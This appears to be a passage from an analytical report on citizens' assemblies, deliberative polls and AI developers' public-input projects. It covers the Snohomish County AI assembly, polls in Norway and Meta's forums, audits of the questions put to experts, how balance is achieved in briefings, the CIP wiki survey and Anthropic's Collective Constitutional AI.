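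margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for 202 people and 14 for 52. Researchers can measure changes in the same people's answers more precisely, but a Colorado legislator should still be wary of small differences between Coloradans and other Americans. The poll is more promising for comparing settings, because the same people discussed several of them. If the questionnaire asked them about the same legal duty for employers, hospitals and landlords, the poll could repeat the juries' comparison with many more participants. Another deliberative poll has covered AI in decisions about refugees, welfare and parole.

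### A county's own tools

In 2025 the broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS used public records to show how local officials in Washington State were writing emails, speeches and even policy with ChatGPT. The reporting led two members of the Snohomish County council to sponsor a resolution supporting a civic assembly, as Americans often call a citizens' assembly. The county is part of the Seattle metropolitan area and has more than 870,000 residents. Civic Genius, part of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June 2026.

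Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and selected 40 residents, who would each receive $500. According to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 32 came on the first day and 29 helped write the final recommendations. Barrett and Greene, a firm that covers state and local government, published this account in partnership with Civic Marketplace, whose chief executive spoke at the assembly, so its praise for the event deserves some caution.

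The organisers' first description of the task assumed that the county would use AI. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* said members would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". The later question, in National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, did not mention efficiency and asked, "How should your local government use AI?" Some members arrived wanting the county not to use AI at all.

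KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes how members received a list of AI tools the county already had, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask a caller. Several members were surprised and annoyed that the county had made these decisions without asking residents. An advantage of starting with particular uses is that people can object to tools they would not have known about if they had only been asked for their general opinion of AI.

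On the second weekend, members acted out scenes. In one, a caller having a heart attack struggled with an AI operator that didn't recognize how serious the situation was. In the county, people still answer every emergency call and Cora only advises them, so the scene showed a use that members feared but the county had not adopted. Members drew on the exercise when they proposed recommendations, and one participant said that almost everyone hated AI calls. Most of them probably hated such calls before the scene, but a second scene in which Cora prompted a human operator to ask a vital question would have represented the county's actual tool more fairly.

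Members voted anonymously, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Proposals with between 50% and 80% support also went into the final report, under the lower label "broad support". The table assesses five of the recommendations that passed.

| Recommendation | Support | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
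| Use AI only when it is the best solution to the problem | 100% | Doesn't say who decides or how |
| Consider present and future effects on the budget | Over 95% | A single paragraph in a memo would satisfy it |
| If an algorithm's outcome harms a resident, "a county employee shall manually verify the outcome and provide an avenue for appeal" | Over 95% | Says who must act and when, but sets no deadline |
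| Tell residents immediately, in plain language or with an obvious banner, that they are dealing with AI | Over 95% | Anyone who contacts the county could check it |
| Audit AI systems "at a frequency determined by the system's risk-based classification" | Over 95% | Lists what to measure, but depends on a classification that somebody still has to make |

The recommendations on appeals and disclosure are better than most of what the Swiss assembly produced, because they give a particular authority something to do. Members also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which could classify the systems and so make the recommendation on audits workable. The only unanimous recommendation is also one of the vaguest, since people who think AI is almost never the best solution and people who think it usually is could both vote for it.

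In an earlier, more precise proposal, one group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5%. A specific number gives people something to disagree about, and when a proposal needs 80% support, even a small minority can block it. A single vote can also decide the result. A recommendation that AI should not replace whole departments or types of job failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, it received 23 votes and needed 24.

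Members also recommended that humans always make the final decision. In the English juries, 31 of 36 people preferred the most accurate system for stroke diagnosis even though it gave no explanation, which at least suggests that people's demands on AI depend on what it is doing. "The county's use of AI" covers settings as different as emergency calls, licence plates, staff training and accounts. If members had voted separately on whether each use needed a final human decision, they might have made exceptions for some of the more mundane ones.

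The assembly heard from university professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county employees. The county executive kept staff away to keep the process independent, although Nate Nehring, one of the council members behind the resolution, had recommended sending people from the IT department. This was a serious omission because the assembly was asked about particular tools. An emergency operator could have told members what Cora gets wrong and what happens when an operator ignores it. The organisers could have let staff testify and then had them leave the room to protect the assembly's independence.

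### What a familiar use can leave out

Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, joined the Snohomish assembly partly because she was worried about AI's effect on the environment. She told KNKX that facilitators were "very dismissive" of such concerns and kept steering the group back to its topic. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that facilitators had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls directly.

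That reply is reasonable in principle but fits this case badly. By 25 June, less than three weeks after the assembly's final weekend, the council had paused data centre development for at least six months while it worked on permanent policies (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). So the county did have power over the subject that Rhodes wanted to discuss. The organisers had not banned the subject altogether, since one of the acted scenes featured data centres and some recommendations dealt with environmental impacts. But Rhodes and a few others had to write their fuller list in their own time, and it went into the report as an appendix.

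Other effects can't be seen by examining a single use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good applicant has a 50% chance of rejection by each of ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same software and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 1 in 2. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so an assembly that looked closely at one employer could approve of everything it saw and miss that half of such applicants would be rejected by all ten. Similarly, no single employer's decision accounts for the total number of jobs that AI removes.

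Defenders of starting small can reply that a wide remit doesn't guarantee attention to these effects either. The Swiss assembly chose its own issues and still made no proposal to limit AI's power to decide on its own. It would be better for an assembly to study more than one use and then ask what they have in common. The hiring assembly could look at a supermarket, a hospital and a law firm, and find that all three buy their software from the same company. Organisers should also set aside an hour for members to discuss, and then vote on, whatever they think the chosen uses have left out, so that people like Rhodes don't have to do this in their own time.

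Critics also worry that starting from harm makes people forget benefits. The May 2024 experiment with mock news articles gives this some support, since the article on risks had the stronger effect. If the hiring assembly heard only from rejected applicants, its members would have little reason to think about an applicant the software picked out after recruiters had always overlooked them.

But a particular use need not be a harmful one. The English jurors considered cases involving strokes and kidneys, and mostly chose the system that would save more lives even though they could not see how it worked. In Snohomish, Hillary Moralez came hoping to stop the county's use of AI and left thinking that it could help with services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, came to give more weight to its social effects. Two people's accounts prove little about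 the other 27, but they suggest that concrete cases do not push everyone towards fear. The danger comes from choosing only cases that went wrong, which organisers can avoid by including successful ones.

Advice on one system can also go out of date quickly. The English jurors compared three kinds of software typical in 2019. An employer in 2026 might use a language model that writes a fluent explanation for every rejection, whether or not it matches how the model reached its decision. That employer would no longer face the jurors' choice between accuracy and explanation. Laws change too. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that state legislators voted in 2026 to repeal much of the Act that Stanford's participants had discussed the previous October.

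Some of the advice outlasts the system it was about. The jurors thought rejected applicants should learn something they could use next time. That still applies to a language model, and its explanations can be tested by checking whether applicants who act on them do any better. Snohomish's rule that residents must know when they are dealing with AI also applies whichever product the county buys. A 15% limit on errors would need revising as systems improve, so an assembly that sets a number should also say who may change it and when. Mhindra Lukka, another member of the Snohomish assembly, saw the proposed oversight board partly as a way to deal with issues that members had no time to consider or that had not yet come up.

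## Briefings and expert testimony

The Snohomish assembly heard from professors, company leaders and a former prime minister, but from nobody who worked with the county's AI tools. Besides choosing the witnesses, somebody has to write the briefing material, check it, put the speakers in order and decide which of the participants' questions the experts will answer.

### Who writes, who checks and who answers

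Meta commissioned a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in October 2023. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab directed its design, working with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The agenda consisted of 38 policy proposals, and the briefing gave background and arguments for and against them. An advisory committee vetted this material and provided many of the experts who answered questions.

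When members of the committee that checks the briefing also testify, they know what participants have read and can clear up misunderstandings. But if the committee overlooks a subject when checking the briefing, its members are unlikely to raise it when they speak. An organiser could reduce this risk by also inviting one or two experts who didn't check the briefing.

The briefing also structured the discussions. Stanford's online platform moderated the small groups without a human facilitator. It managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members to talk, and took each group through the proposals and the arguments on each side. Even participants who had skipped the briefing would therefore have encountered its arguments.

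The order of speakers can matter too. If a computer scientist opens the hiring assembly with a talk on error rates, a lawyer who speaks afterwards about appeals will seem to be offering a remedy for errors. If the lawyer goes first, members may see appeals as something applicants deserve even when the software is right.

Participants have the most control over the questions they put to experts, but organisers still need a way to choose which ones to ask. Voting at each table can exclude a question that many participants share, even though it is simple and looks fair. If the hiring assembly had ten tables of ten, and three people at each table wanted to ask about appeals, those 30 people, almost a third of the assembly, could lose the vote at every table and the experts would never hear their question.

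### Auditing the questions put to experts

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to audit whether the questions put to experts represent participants' interests, using a principle called justified representation. If n participants each propose a question and the experts have time for k of them, any group of n/k participants with a shared interest should get one of the k places. In an assembly of 100 with time for ten questions, ten members who all want to know about appeals should get one question on that topic.

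To apply the principle, the audit estimates how well a selection of questions serves each participant. A language model turns every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the audit compares these lists to calculate how similar two questions are. The selection's score for each participant is the similarity between that person's question and the closest one selected.

The audit then looks for groups that the selection overlooked. A group counts as overlooked if there is some proposed question that suits every one of its members better than the selection suits any of them. If c is the size of the largest such group, the score is

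α = c × k / n

A selection passes if α is below 1. Suppose the largest overlooked group in the hiring assembly consists of 14 members who asked about compensation for wrongly rejected applicants. Then α is 14 × 10 / 100 = 1.4, and the selection fails.

De and colleagues applied the audit to 12 past sessions: eight from a 2023 poll on reforming the American political system, two from Meta's chatbot forum and two from a Meta forum on AI agents in 2024. The moderators' questions failed in six sessions, including one from each Meta forum. The worst score was 2.23, for a chatbot session in which moderators chose 11 of 293 proposed questions. The largest overlooked group accounted for about a fifth of the proposed questions. Choosing 11 at random would have scored 1.27 on average.

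A program that searched the proposed questions for the most representative selection scored between 0.24 and 0.53 in every session. The researchers also had GPT-4o write new questions summarising the proposals. When they generated 100 sets and kept the best, it passed every time. The average set failed in three sessions, including both from the chatbot forum, and in one of those three the moderators' own selection had passed. An organiser who asks a language model for one set of questions and doesn't audit it could therefore do worse than a human moderator.

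The audit treats each proposed question as one participant, but in these polls small groups proposed and ranked questions together. The forum that produced those 293 questions had 1,545 participants. A concern that lost out in the small groups may not appear in the data.

Similar wording also doesn't always mean that people want the same thing. "Does the software treat older applicants fairly?" and "Does the software discriminate against older applicants?" may come from people with opposite suspicions. This matters less for questions than it would for opinions, since one good answer from an expert would serve both people.

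More importantly, the audit compares the selection only with questions participants thought of. If a briefing leads nearly everyone to ask about privacy, a selection made up almost entirely of privacy questions can pass. The audit can show that organisers passed on participants' questions fairly, but not whether the briefing narrowed the questions they thought of.

Researchers from Meta and Stanford's lab did this work, so they published unflattering results about their own organisations' forums. They also added the audit to Stanford's platform, where moderators can use it to check a selection before the experts see it.

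### A Norwegian poll on AI in public services

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, studied how a briefing and discussion affected people's views on AI in government. They held two one-day deliberative polls in Norway in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Participants considered whether officials should use AI to decide where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole.

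According to the article's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population and recruited 207, of whom 118 deliberated and 89 served as controls. Of the participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants.

Participants read information material and discussed it in small groups. Each group voted for two questions, and a moderator from the research team asked experts the most popular ones. The groups then repeated the process with new points for discussion. Before and after the event, participants rated their support for each use on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (support very strongly).

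| Use of AI | Participants' average support before | After | Effect compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | +0.94 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to a meeting | 4.32 | 5.17 | +0.85 |
| Deciding on parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | +1.00 |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of the three effects, but a sample of this size leaves wide margins of error. The effect for parole could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6. The headings for refugees and parole seem to be swapped in the supplement's regression results, so the results in the last column are matched to the group averages rather than to those headings.

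Participants also rated their own knowledge higher after a day of reading, discussion and expert answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "little knowledge" and 3 "somewhat good knowledge", their average rating rose from 2.4 to 2.8 for AI, from 2.1 to 2.6 for how officials settle refugees, and from 2.1 to 2.5 for how officials choose people for sick-leave meetings. All three averages were still below "somewhat good knowledge". The control group's ratings hardly changed.

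People's ratings of their own understanding may not match what they know. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which explaining how a model worked helped people answer factual questions but could leave them feeling they understood it less. A later study of a different use of AI found the opposite.

### Two forums for Meta

The 2023 chatbot forum took place over one weekend, with 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered five factual questions before and after the event, and the briefing contained all the answers. The largest gains were on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or present something false as fact. Correct answers rose from 39.5% to 60% in Germany, but only from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil. Even after the event, fewer than half of the participants in each country could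 pick an accurate description of how chatbots work.

Participants and controls also rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table gives the largest shift in each country.

| Country | Proposal | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Chatbots use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
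| Germany | Chatbots get their information mainly from organisations in the user's country | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Chatbots use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| United States | Chatbots use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

The German result is the least convincing. More than half of the difference comes from a fall among the controls, who had started 0.7 points above the participants. The two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 rated proposals before the forum began, so some of their later movement may just be two unusual samples moving back towards the average.

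Most opinions moved little. Of 144 comparisons with controls (36 proposals in each of four countries), 30 showed statistically significant shifts; chance alone would produce about seven. Only four of the significant shifts were in the United States. Fourteen proposals showed no significant shift in any country, including letting chatbots personalise their answers using people's online activity, letting a chatbot assistant say things that some people might find offensive, and making chatbots inoffensive by default. After the forum, about two-thirds of participants or more in every country supported making chatbots inoffensive by default.

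The Stanford lab argues that an unchanged opinion is also a result, because participants kept it after hearing the arguments against it. This is reasonable, but the average can also stay steady when participants move in opposite directions. In Germany, average support for letting chatbots give offensive answers hardly changed, while people aged 18 to 24 and those over 25 moved further apart.

Meta's 2024 forum was about AI agents rather than chatbots. It had nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also surveyed a control group of 1,033 people. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes which opinions changed but gives few figures. By the end, more participants agreed that agents save companies time and resources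 and help people become more creative, and fewer agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive.

Fewer participants also agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI. In the 2023 forum, agreement with a similar statement about chatbots rose in every country, including by 10.6 percentage points in Spain. The two forums differed in their countries, technology and briefing, so it is impossible to tell which difference reversed the direction. But the reversal suggests that this format doesn't make people more optimistic about everything AI might do.

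### Whether information makes people favour AI

Arnesen and colleagues found that participants became more supportive of AI after learning more about its uses. Results from Meta's forums seem similar. In 2023, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, by between 4.1 percentage points in Brazil and 8.8 in Spain. These results don't establish that people oppose AI because they don't understand it.

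The Norwegian poll can show that the event raised both knowledge and support, but not that knowledge raised support. If knowledge were the only cause, its effect would be

effect of knowledge on support = effect of the event on support / effect of the event on knowledge

For sick-leave meetings, the event raised support by 0.85 points and self-rated knowledge by 0.48 points compared with controls. If the gain in knowledge explained the whole rise in support, a single step from little knowledge to somewhat good knowledge would have to raise support by about 1.8 points (0.85 / 0.48) on a seven-point scale. The figures for refugees give the same result. That would be a very large effect, since the standard deviation of participants' support before the event was only 1.5 points for sick-leave meetings and 1.3 for refugees. Self-ratings are a rough measure of knowledge, but something else about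 the event probably mattered too.

One possible reason support rose is that the briefing, which was the same for all participants in a forum, described benefits they had not thought of. Equally accurate material about cases in which officials had relied too heavily on software might have reduced support. Participants in the 2023 forum also seem to have absorbed unfavorable information. The share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, even as more people there came to see AI's impact as positive.

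The organisers' choice of uses could also affect the result. In Norway, support rose by roughly the same amount for all three, which suggests that people had become more favourable to AI in government generally. But the differences between uses remained. Parole had the least support at both the start and the end, much as the English jurors were most reluctant to give up explanation for accuracy in criminal justice. Support might have started lower and risen less if the poll had been about facial recognition by the police or detecting benefit fraud. Saying yes also required little commitment, since two of the questions were about "opening up" the use of AI and the third was about being open to it.

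Support also rose in the poll run by Norwegian researchers, so sponsorship cannot be the whole explanation. But James Fishkin and Alice Siu of Stanford worked on both the Norwegian article and Meta's forums, and both projects used the deliberative poll format. A similar result from a team with different methods would be stronger evidence.

The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of topics and the presentation of results. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum. At its November 2025 forum on AI wearables, participants considered trade-offs involved in sharing data, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", though it adds that people want transparency and controls.

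Summaries sometimes separate a finding from the condition participants attached to it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants favoured human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues. According to CDDRL, they wanted the agent to tell users when it was picking up on such cues and responding in a human-like way. The press release mentions a general preference for transparency in its next point, but a reader who quoted only the first point would make participants sound much more enthusiastic than they were.

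Broxmeyer (2024) announced the chatbot results for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, alongside the company's view that openness in AI leads to more innovation and safer products. Meta has a commercial reason to emphasise approval, but the results shouldn't be dismissed on that ground, because the largest shifts in Brazil and the United States were against using people's conversations without telling them.

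Using AI may also have changed participants' views of it. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points during the 2023 forum, and use of AI also rose during the 2024 forum. Someone who tries a chatbot for the first time and finds it useful may think better of AI without learning anything from the experts.

Discussion itself may also affect participants' answers, and the University of Maryland's surveys on AI policy suggest a comparison without it. Respondents read arguments for and against each proposal before they give an opinion, but they don't discuss the proposals with one another. If a survey and a deliberative poll used the same arguments on the same proposals with similar people, any difference in the final answers would come from discussion and expert testimony. A survey can also vary the arguments easily, for instance by giving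 half of the respondents a different case against the proposal. Comparing the Maryland surveys with Meta's forums can't isolate the effect of discussion and testimony, because the proposals differ too.

Schmude and colleagues more directly compared learning alone with learning in a group. Their 43 participants, who had little or no technical knowledge, considered an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Twelve people worked alone, and 31 worked in eight groups. Everyone had the same explanations and the same total time with them. They answered questions about a fictional job-seeker, such as whether he could appeal, and decided whether the agency should use the system.

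People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the questions about Harald. Those in groups used the explanations to build a shared understanding and find arguments for and against the system. The study was small and qualitative, and the researchers recruited many of the groups through organisations, so it can't reliably estimate the difference. It still gives some reason to doubt that knowledge and good discussion always increase together. An organiser who cuts reading time to make room for conversation may get a wider range of arguments from people who understand the system less well.

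People in these polls became more willing to accept some uses of AI, and in Meta's forums they attached conditions to their acceptance. The evidence better supports this narrower conclusion than the claim that informed people favour AI. In three of the four countries in the 2023 forum, participants turned significantly against chatbots using past conversations without informing the user, but became significantly more favourable if users were informed and could see and delete their history. A company that responded by explaining AI better, without giving users those controls, would have misunderstood the results.

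### What counts as balance

*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polling as a standard for judging how language models affect their users' opinions. It treats the polling's influence as beneficial partly because participants receive balanced material and question competing experts. The standard therefore depends heavily on balance, and people disagree about what balance requires.

The simplest rule is to give each side equal time. Outsiders can easily check it, and a sponsor can't easily gain an advantage by inviting four supporters and one critic. The rule works well for questions of value, such as whether faster hiring is worth less contact with human recruiters, but badly for questions of fact. Suppose nine out of ten sound studies found that a hiring program gave older applicants lower scores than equally qualified younger ones. If one expert spent 20 minutes defending the nine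 studies and another spent 20 minutes defending the tenth, members would probably leave thinking the evidence was evenly split.

Giving each view time in proportion to its support among experts would fix that, but somebody must decide who counts as an expert. Most machine learning researchers might think that the program's errors are manageable, while most employment lawyers might think it breaks the law. Expertise in how software works does not give anyone special authority on how much unfairness to accept. A proportional rule could also leave little time for a minority view that turns out to be right, especially on a subject such as loss of control, where experts disagree widely.

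Others want people affected by a system to testify. A rejected applicant can tell members what the rejection email said and whether anyone answered the phone, details the engineer who built the software may never have learned. But members may remember a moving story long after they have forgotten how common such cases are. Affected people also have differing views, so the hiring assembly should hear from someone whom the software rejected unfairly, someone it picked out after years of being overlooked, and a recruiter who has to work with it.

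These rules conflict less if organisers apply them to different parts of the briefing. Experts from several fields can jointly summarise the facts, including how strong the evidence is and where they disagree. Advocates of each policy option can then have equal time. Affected people can describe what happens in practice, and an expert can say how typical their experiences are. Members may still give a story more weight than the statistics.

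Organisers should publish whichever rule they choose before they select the speakers. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes a method of selecting arguments for deliberative polls and evaluates the balance between sides. Outsiders can audit the method, and users can configure it. A published rule would have made it harder for the organisers of the Belgian panel to change the experts in response to participants becoming critical.

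Organisers can follow a rule for dividing time between the sides and still leave a side out. Bacchi (2024), in *Citizens assemblies and WPR some thoughts*, argues that the way organisers frame the problem always limits deliberative forums, and that the recommendations will reflect those limits. For example, the chatbot forum's proposals set several conditions for a chatbot's use of past conversations, but none addressed whether companies should keep those conversations at all.

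### When to brief people

When a briefing comes late, participants weigh it against what they have already written, as the virtual worlds panel did with its early visions. By the time they learn that an idea rests on a mistake, they may have argued for it, voted on it and grown attached to it. Correcting it then means rewriting a text that the group regards as its own.

An early briefing avoids this problem but may determine what participants discuss. Experts' phrases can also end up in the report as members' opinions, as they did in Climate Assembly UK. People who have just learned a subject's vocabulary will naturally use it, and they may find it hard to describe a concern for which the briefing gave them no words.

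The Norwegian poll and Meta's forums partly solve the problem by alternating discussion with expert answers. Participants talk first and experts then answer their questions, so misunderstandings surface in time to be corrected. In Norway, participants could also draw on the first round of answers in their second discussion. However, participants still read the briefing materials first, so the materials can define the subject before discussion begins.

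Schmude and colleagues used a more flexible briefing. They gave participants a mock newspaper article on the merits and risks of the employment algorithm and asked for an initial decision. They then handed out four basic sheets, one each on the system's data, technical details, use and context, along with an overview of 32 more that participants could request. The sheets covered topics such as who operated the system and what it was for. Earlier research had found that people without technical training want to know a system's purpose and which institution is responsible for it, information that technical explanations tend to leave out.

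Under this approach, the hiring assembly could begin by asking members to write down what they want to know before they read anything. They would then receive a short primer and request further material as they needed it. Experts would come after the first discussion and return once there was a draft. This takes more work than a single morning of lectures, because experts must be available twice and somebody must prepare information sheets that members may never request.

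Organisers have to volunteer some information, because members can't ask about something they have no reason to suspect. They might never think to ask, for example, whether competing employers use the same software. To test whether the timing of a briefing matters, organisers could randomly assign half of the tables to read the primer before their first discussion and the other half to read it afterwards, then ask every table for a list of issues at the end of the day. If the tables that read it first produced shorter lists that followed the primer's headings, the early briefing would have narrowed the agenda. Factual errors that the other tables still defended in their final recommendations would mean that the primer had reached them too late.

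## Statements, values and cases in developers' public-input projects

AI developers' public-input projects usually run online and take minutes rather than days. Participants get little briefing, so most of their idea of the subject comes from the task, which might be to complete a sentence, vote on a rule or judge a chatbot's answer. The task also determines whether the developer gets a ranking of worries, a list of principles or opinions on particular answers.

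### Completing a sentence for OpenAI

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project ran a two-week wiki survey of 1,000 Americans, a sample matched to the census by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results. In a wiki survey, as in Polis, participants can add short statements for one another to vote on. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, proposed the method to get figures like those of an ordinary survey while staying open to answers that researchers had not expected.

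Participants saw an unfinished sentence about making AI safe for the public, which broke off after the words "I want to make sure". They were shown two endings at a time and picked the one they preferred. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that the organisers hoped the answers would guide evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves. They therefore wrote the seed statements, 92 endings for the first participants to vote on, with such tests in mind. One was that a language model "does not pretend to be human", which researchers can check.

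Moderators screened participants' statements before others could vote on them. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks, irrelevant statements and statements they thought nobody could act on. One of those judged impossible to act on was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". OpenAI could not have carried out that wish, but it could have learned how many people shared it. A statement at the opposite extreme, about getting rid of regulations and letting AI run wild, stayed in the pool and came last. The results therefore suggest that few people wanted no rules, but they don't measure how many wanted no AI.

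After moderation, the pool had 136 statements, of which participants had written 44. The table gives shortened versions of the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring statements, with their scores out of 100.

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI, since over-reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
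| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is dangerous and needs regulation like that of nuclear weapons | 35 |
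| AI is free to speak as people are | 33 |
| There are no regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five statements. If authorship made no difference to a statement's rank, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330. Statements that arrive late may collect fewer votes, which makes their scores less certain and more likely to be extreme, so the true chance is probably higher. Even so, the organisers' 92 statements seem to have missed how people would express their main concerns.

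The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how society should handle risks, had higher average scores than any category of specific risk. Among the specific risks, misuse scored highest. The project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any particular danger.

The wording of the task may explain part of this result. "I want to make sure" prompts people to think about control, whereas someone completing "What worries me most about AI is" would be more likely to name a harm. A general statement about governance also has an advantage when statements are compared in pairs, because a person who fears scams and a person who fears unemployment can both prefer "sufficient regulations" to the other's fear. Support for regulation in general did not extend to the comparison with nuclear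 weapons, which came third from the bottom.

Some scores are hard to interpret because of how the statements were phrased. The statement about a model that "does just repeat" what users agree with is probably missing the word "not", so its low score may reflect a typing error. The winning statement combines two ideas, so a vote for it doesn't show whether the voter cared more about understanding AI or about relying on it too much. A later conversation between OpenAI and six of the participants helped clarify their concerns. One, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their own way, and worried about losing the ability to think critically. Another feared that governments would rely on AI's decisions until people lost control over their lives.

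### What a priority score measures

The survey tool, All Our Ideas, calculates a priority score from each statement's wins and losses. A score of 67 roughly means the statement would beat a randomly chosen other statement two times out of three. The score therefore depends on which other statements are in the pool.

Take an invented statement that beats governance statements half the time and all others 70% of the time. If g is the share of its rivals that concern governance, then

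score = 50 × g + 70 × (1 − g)

The invented statement scores 60 if half of the statements it is compared with concern governance, and 68 if only a tenth do, although nobody's opinion has changed. In the real survey, 67 was enough for first place and 63 for fifth. The Collective Intelligence Project classed 32 of its 136 statements as governance, and with that proportion the invented statement would score about 65. Changing the mix of statements can also change their ranking, because some do better against governance statements and others against statements about risks.

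The organisers wrote two-thirds of the pool, which influenced the scores even of statements they had not written. A score also doesn't show how many people agree with a statement, because one statement in each pair has to lose even if everyone agrees with both. Most participants may well have wanted people not to become too attached to chatbots, but thought nearly everything else mattered more.

### Voting on rules for a chatbot

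Four other projects gave participants different tasks.

| Project | Participants | Task | Output | Step into training or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | 1,002 Americans | Vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest new ones | A list of principles | An experimental model |
| Moral graph elicitation (funded by OpenAI) | 500 Americans | Explain what a chatbot should consider in a difficult conversation | A map of 85 values | None in the published study |
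| STELA (Google DeepMind) | 44 people from four communities in the United States | Discuss sample conversations | 38 rules, written by researchers | None reported |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank a chatbot's answers and explain why | Rankings, reasons and criteria | Changes to OpenAI's rules for its models |

Anthropic ran its exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. On the web page, the organisers invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and asked, "What rules should our AI follow?" Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements in Polis, and could add their own after 30 votes (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers admitted only people who had recently read about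 generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They added this filter because trials without it had attracted many useless answers. The participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. To choose among them, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement's score was

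GAC = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose 99% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement. If group A is twice as large, 79% of all participants agree, but the statement's score is 0.40. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the final threshold of 0.723.

Anthropic already had a list of principles, which it called a constitution, containing 95 distinct ideas. The researchers added the public's highest-scoring statements to their own list until it also had 95 ideas, so that the two lists would be comparable and training would be more likely to work. The threshold therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on how much agreement a rule ought to have.

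*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI training, describes this process as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly fair, because the formula lets the smaller group block a rule that most participants support. The formula offers less protection to people who don't form their own voting group. If 30 wheelchair users in a sample of 1,000 voted like everyone else on most statements, Polis would not recognise them as a group, and even a unanimous objection from them would barely lower a rule's score.

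Anthropic then used the list in Constitutional AI, its method of training a model with written principles. A model compares two answers to a user and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic then trains the chatbot on many such choices. The researchers therefore reworded "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

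| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, a type of rating borrowed from chess. A lead of 22 points means raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. That 22-point difference, in harmlessness, was barely significant, and the difference in helpfulness was not significant.

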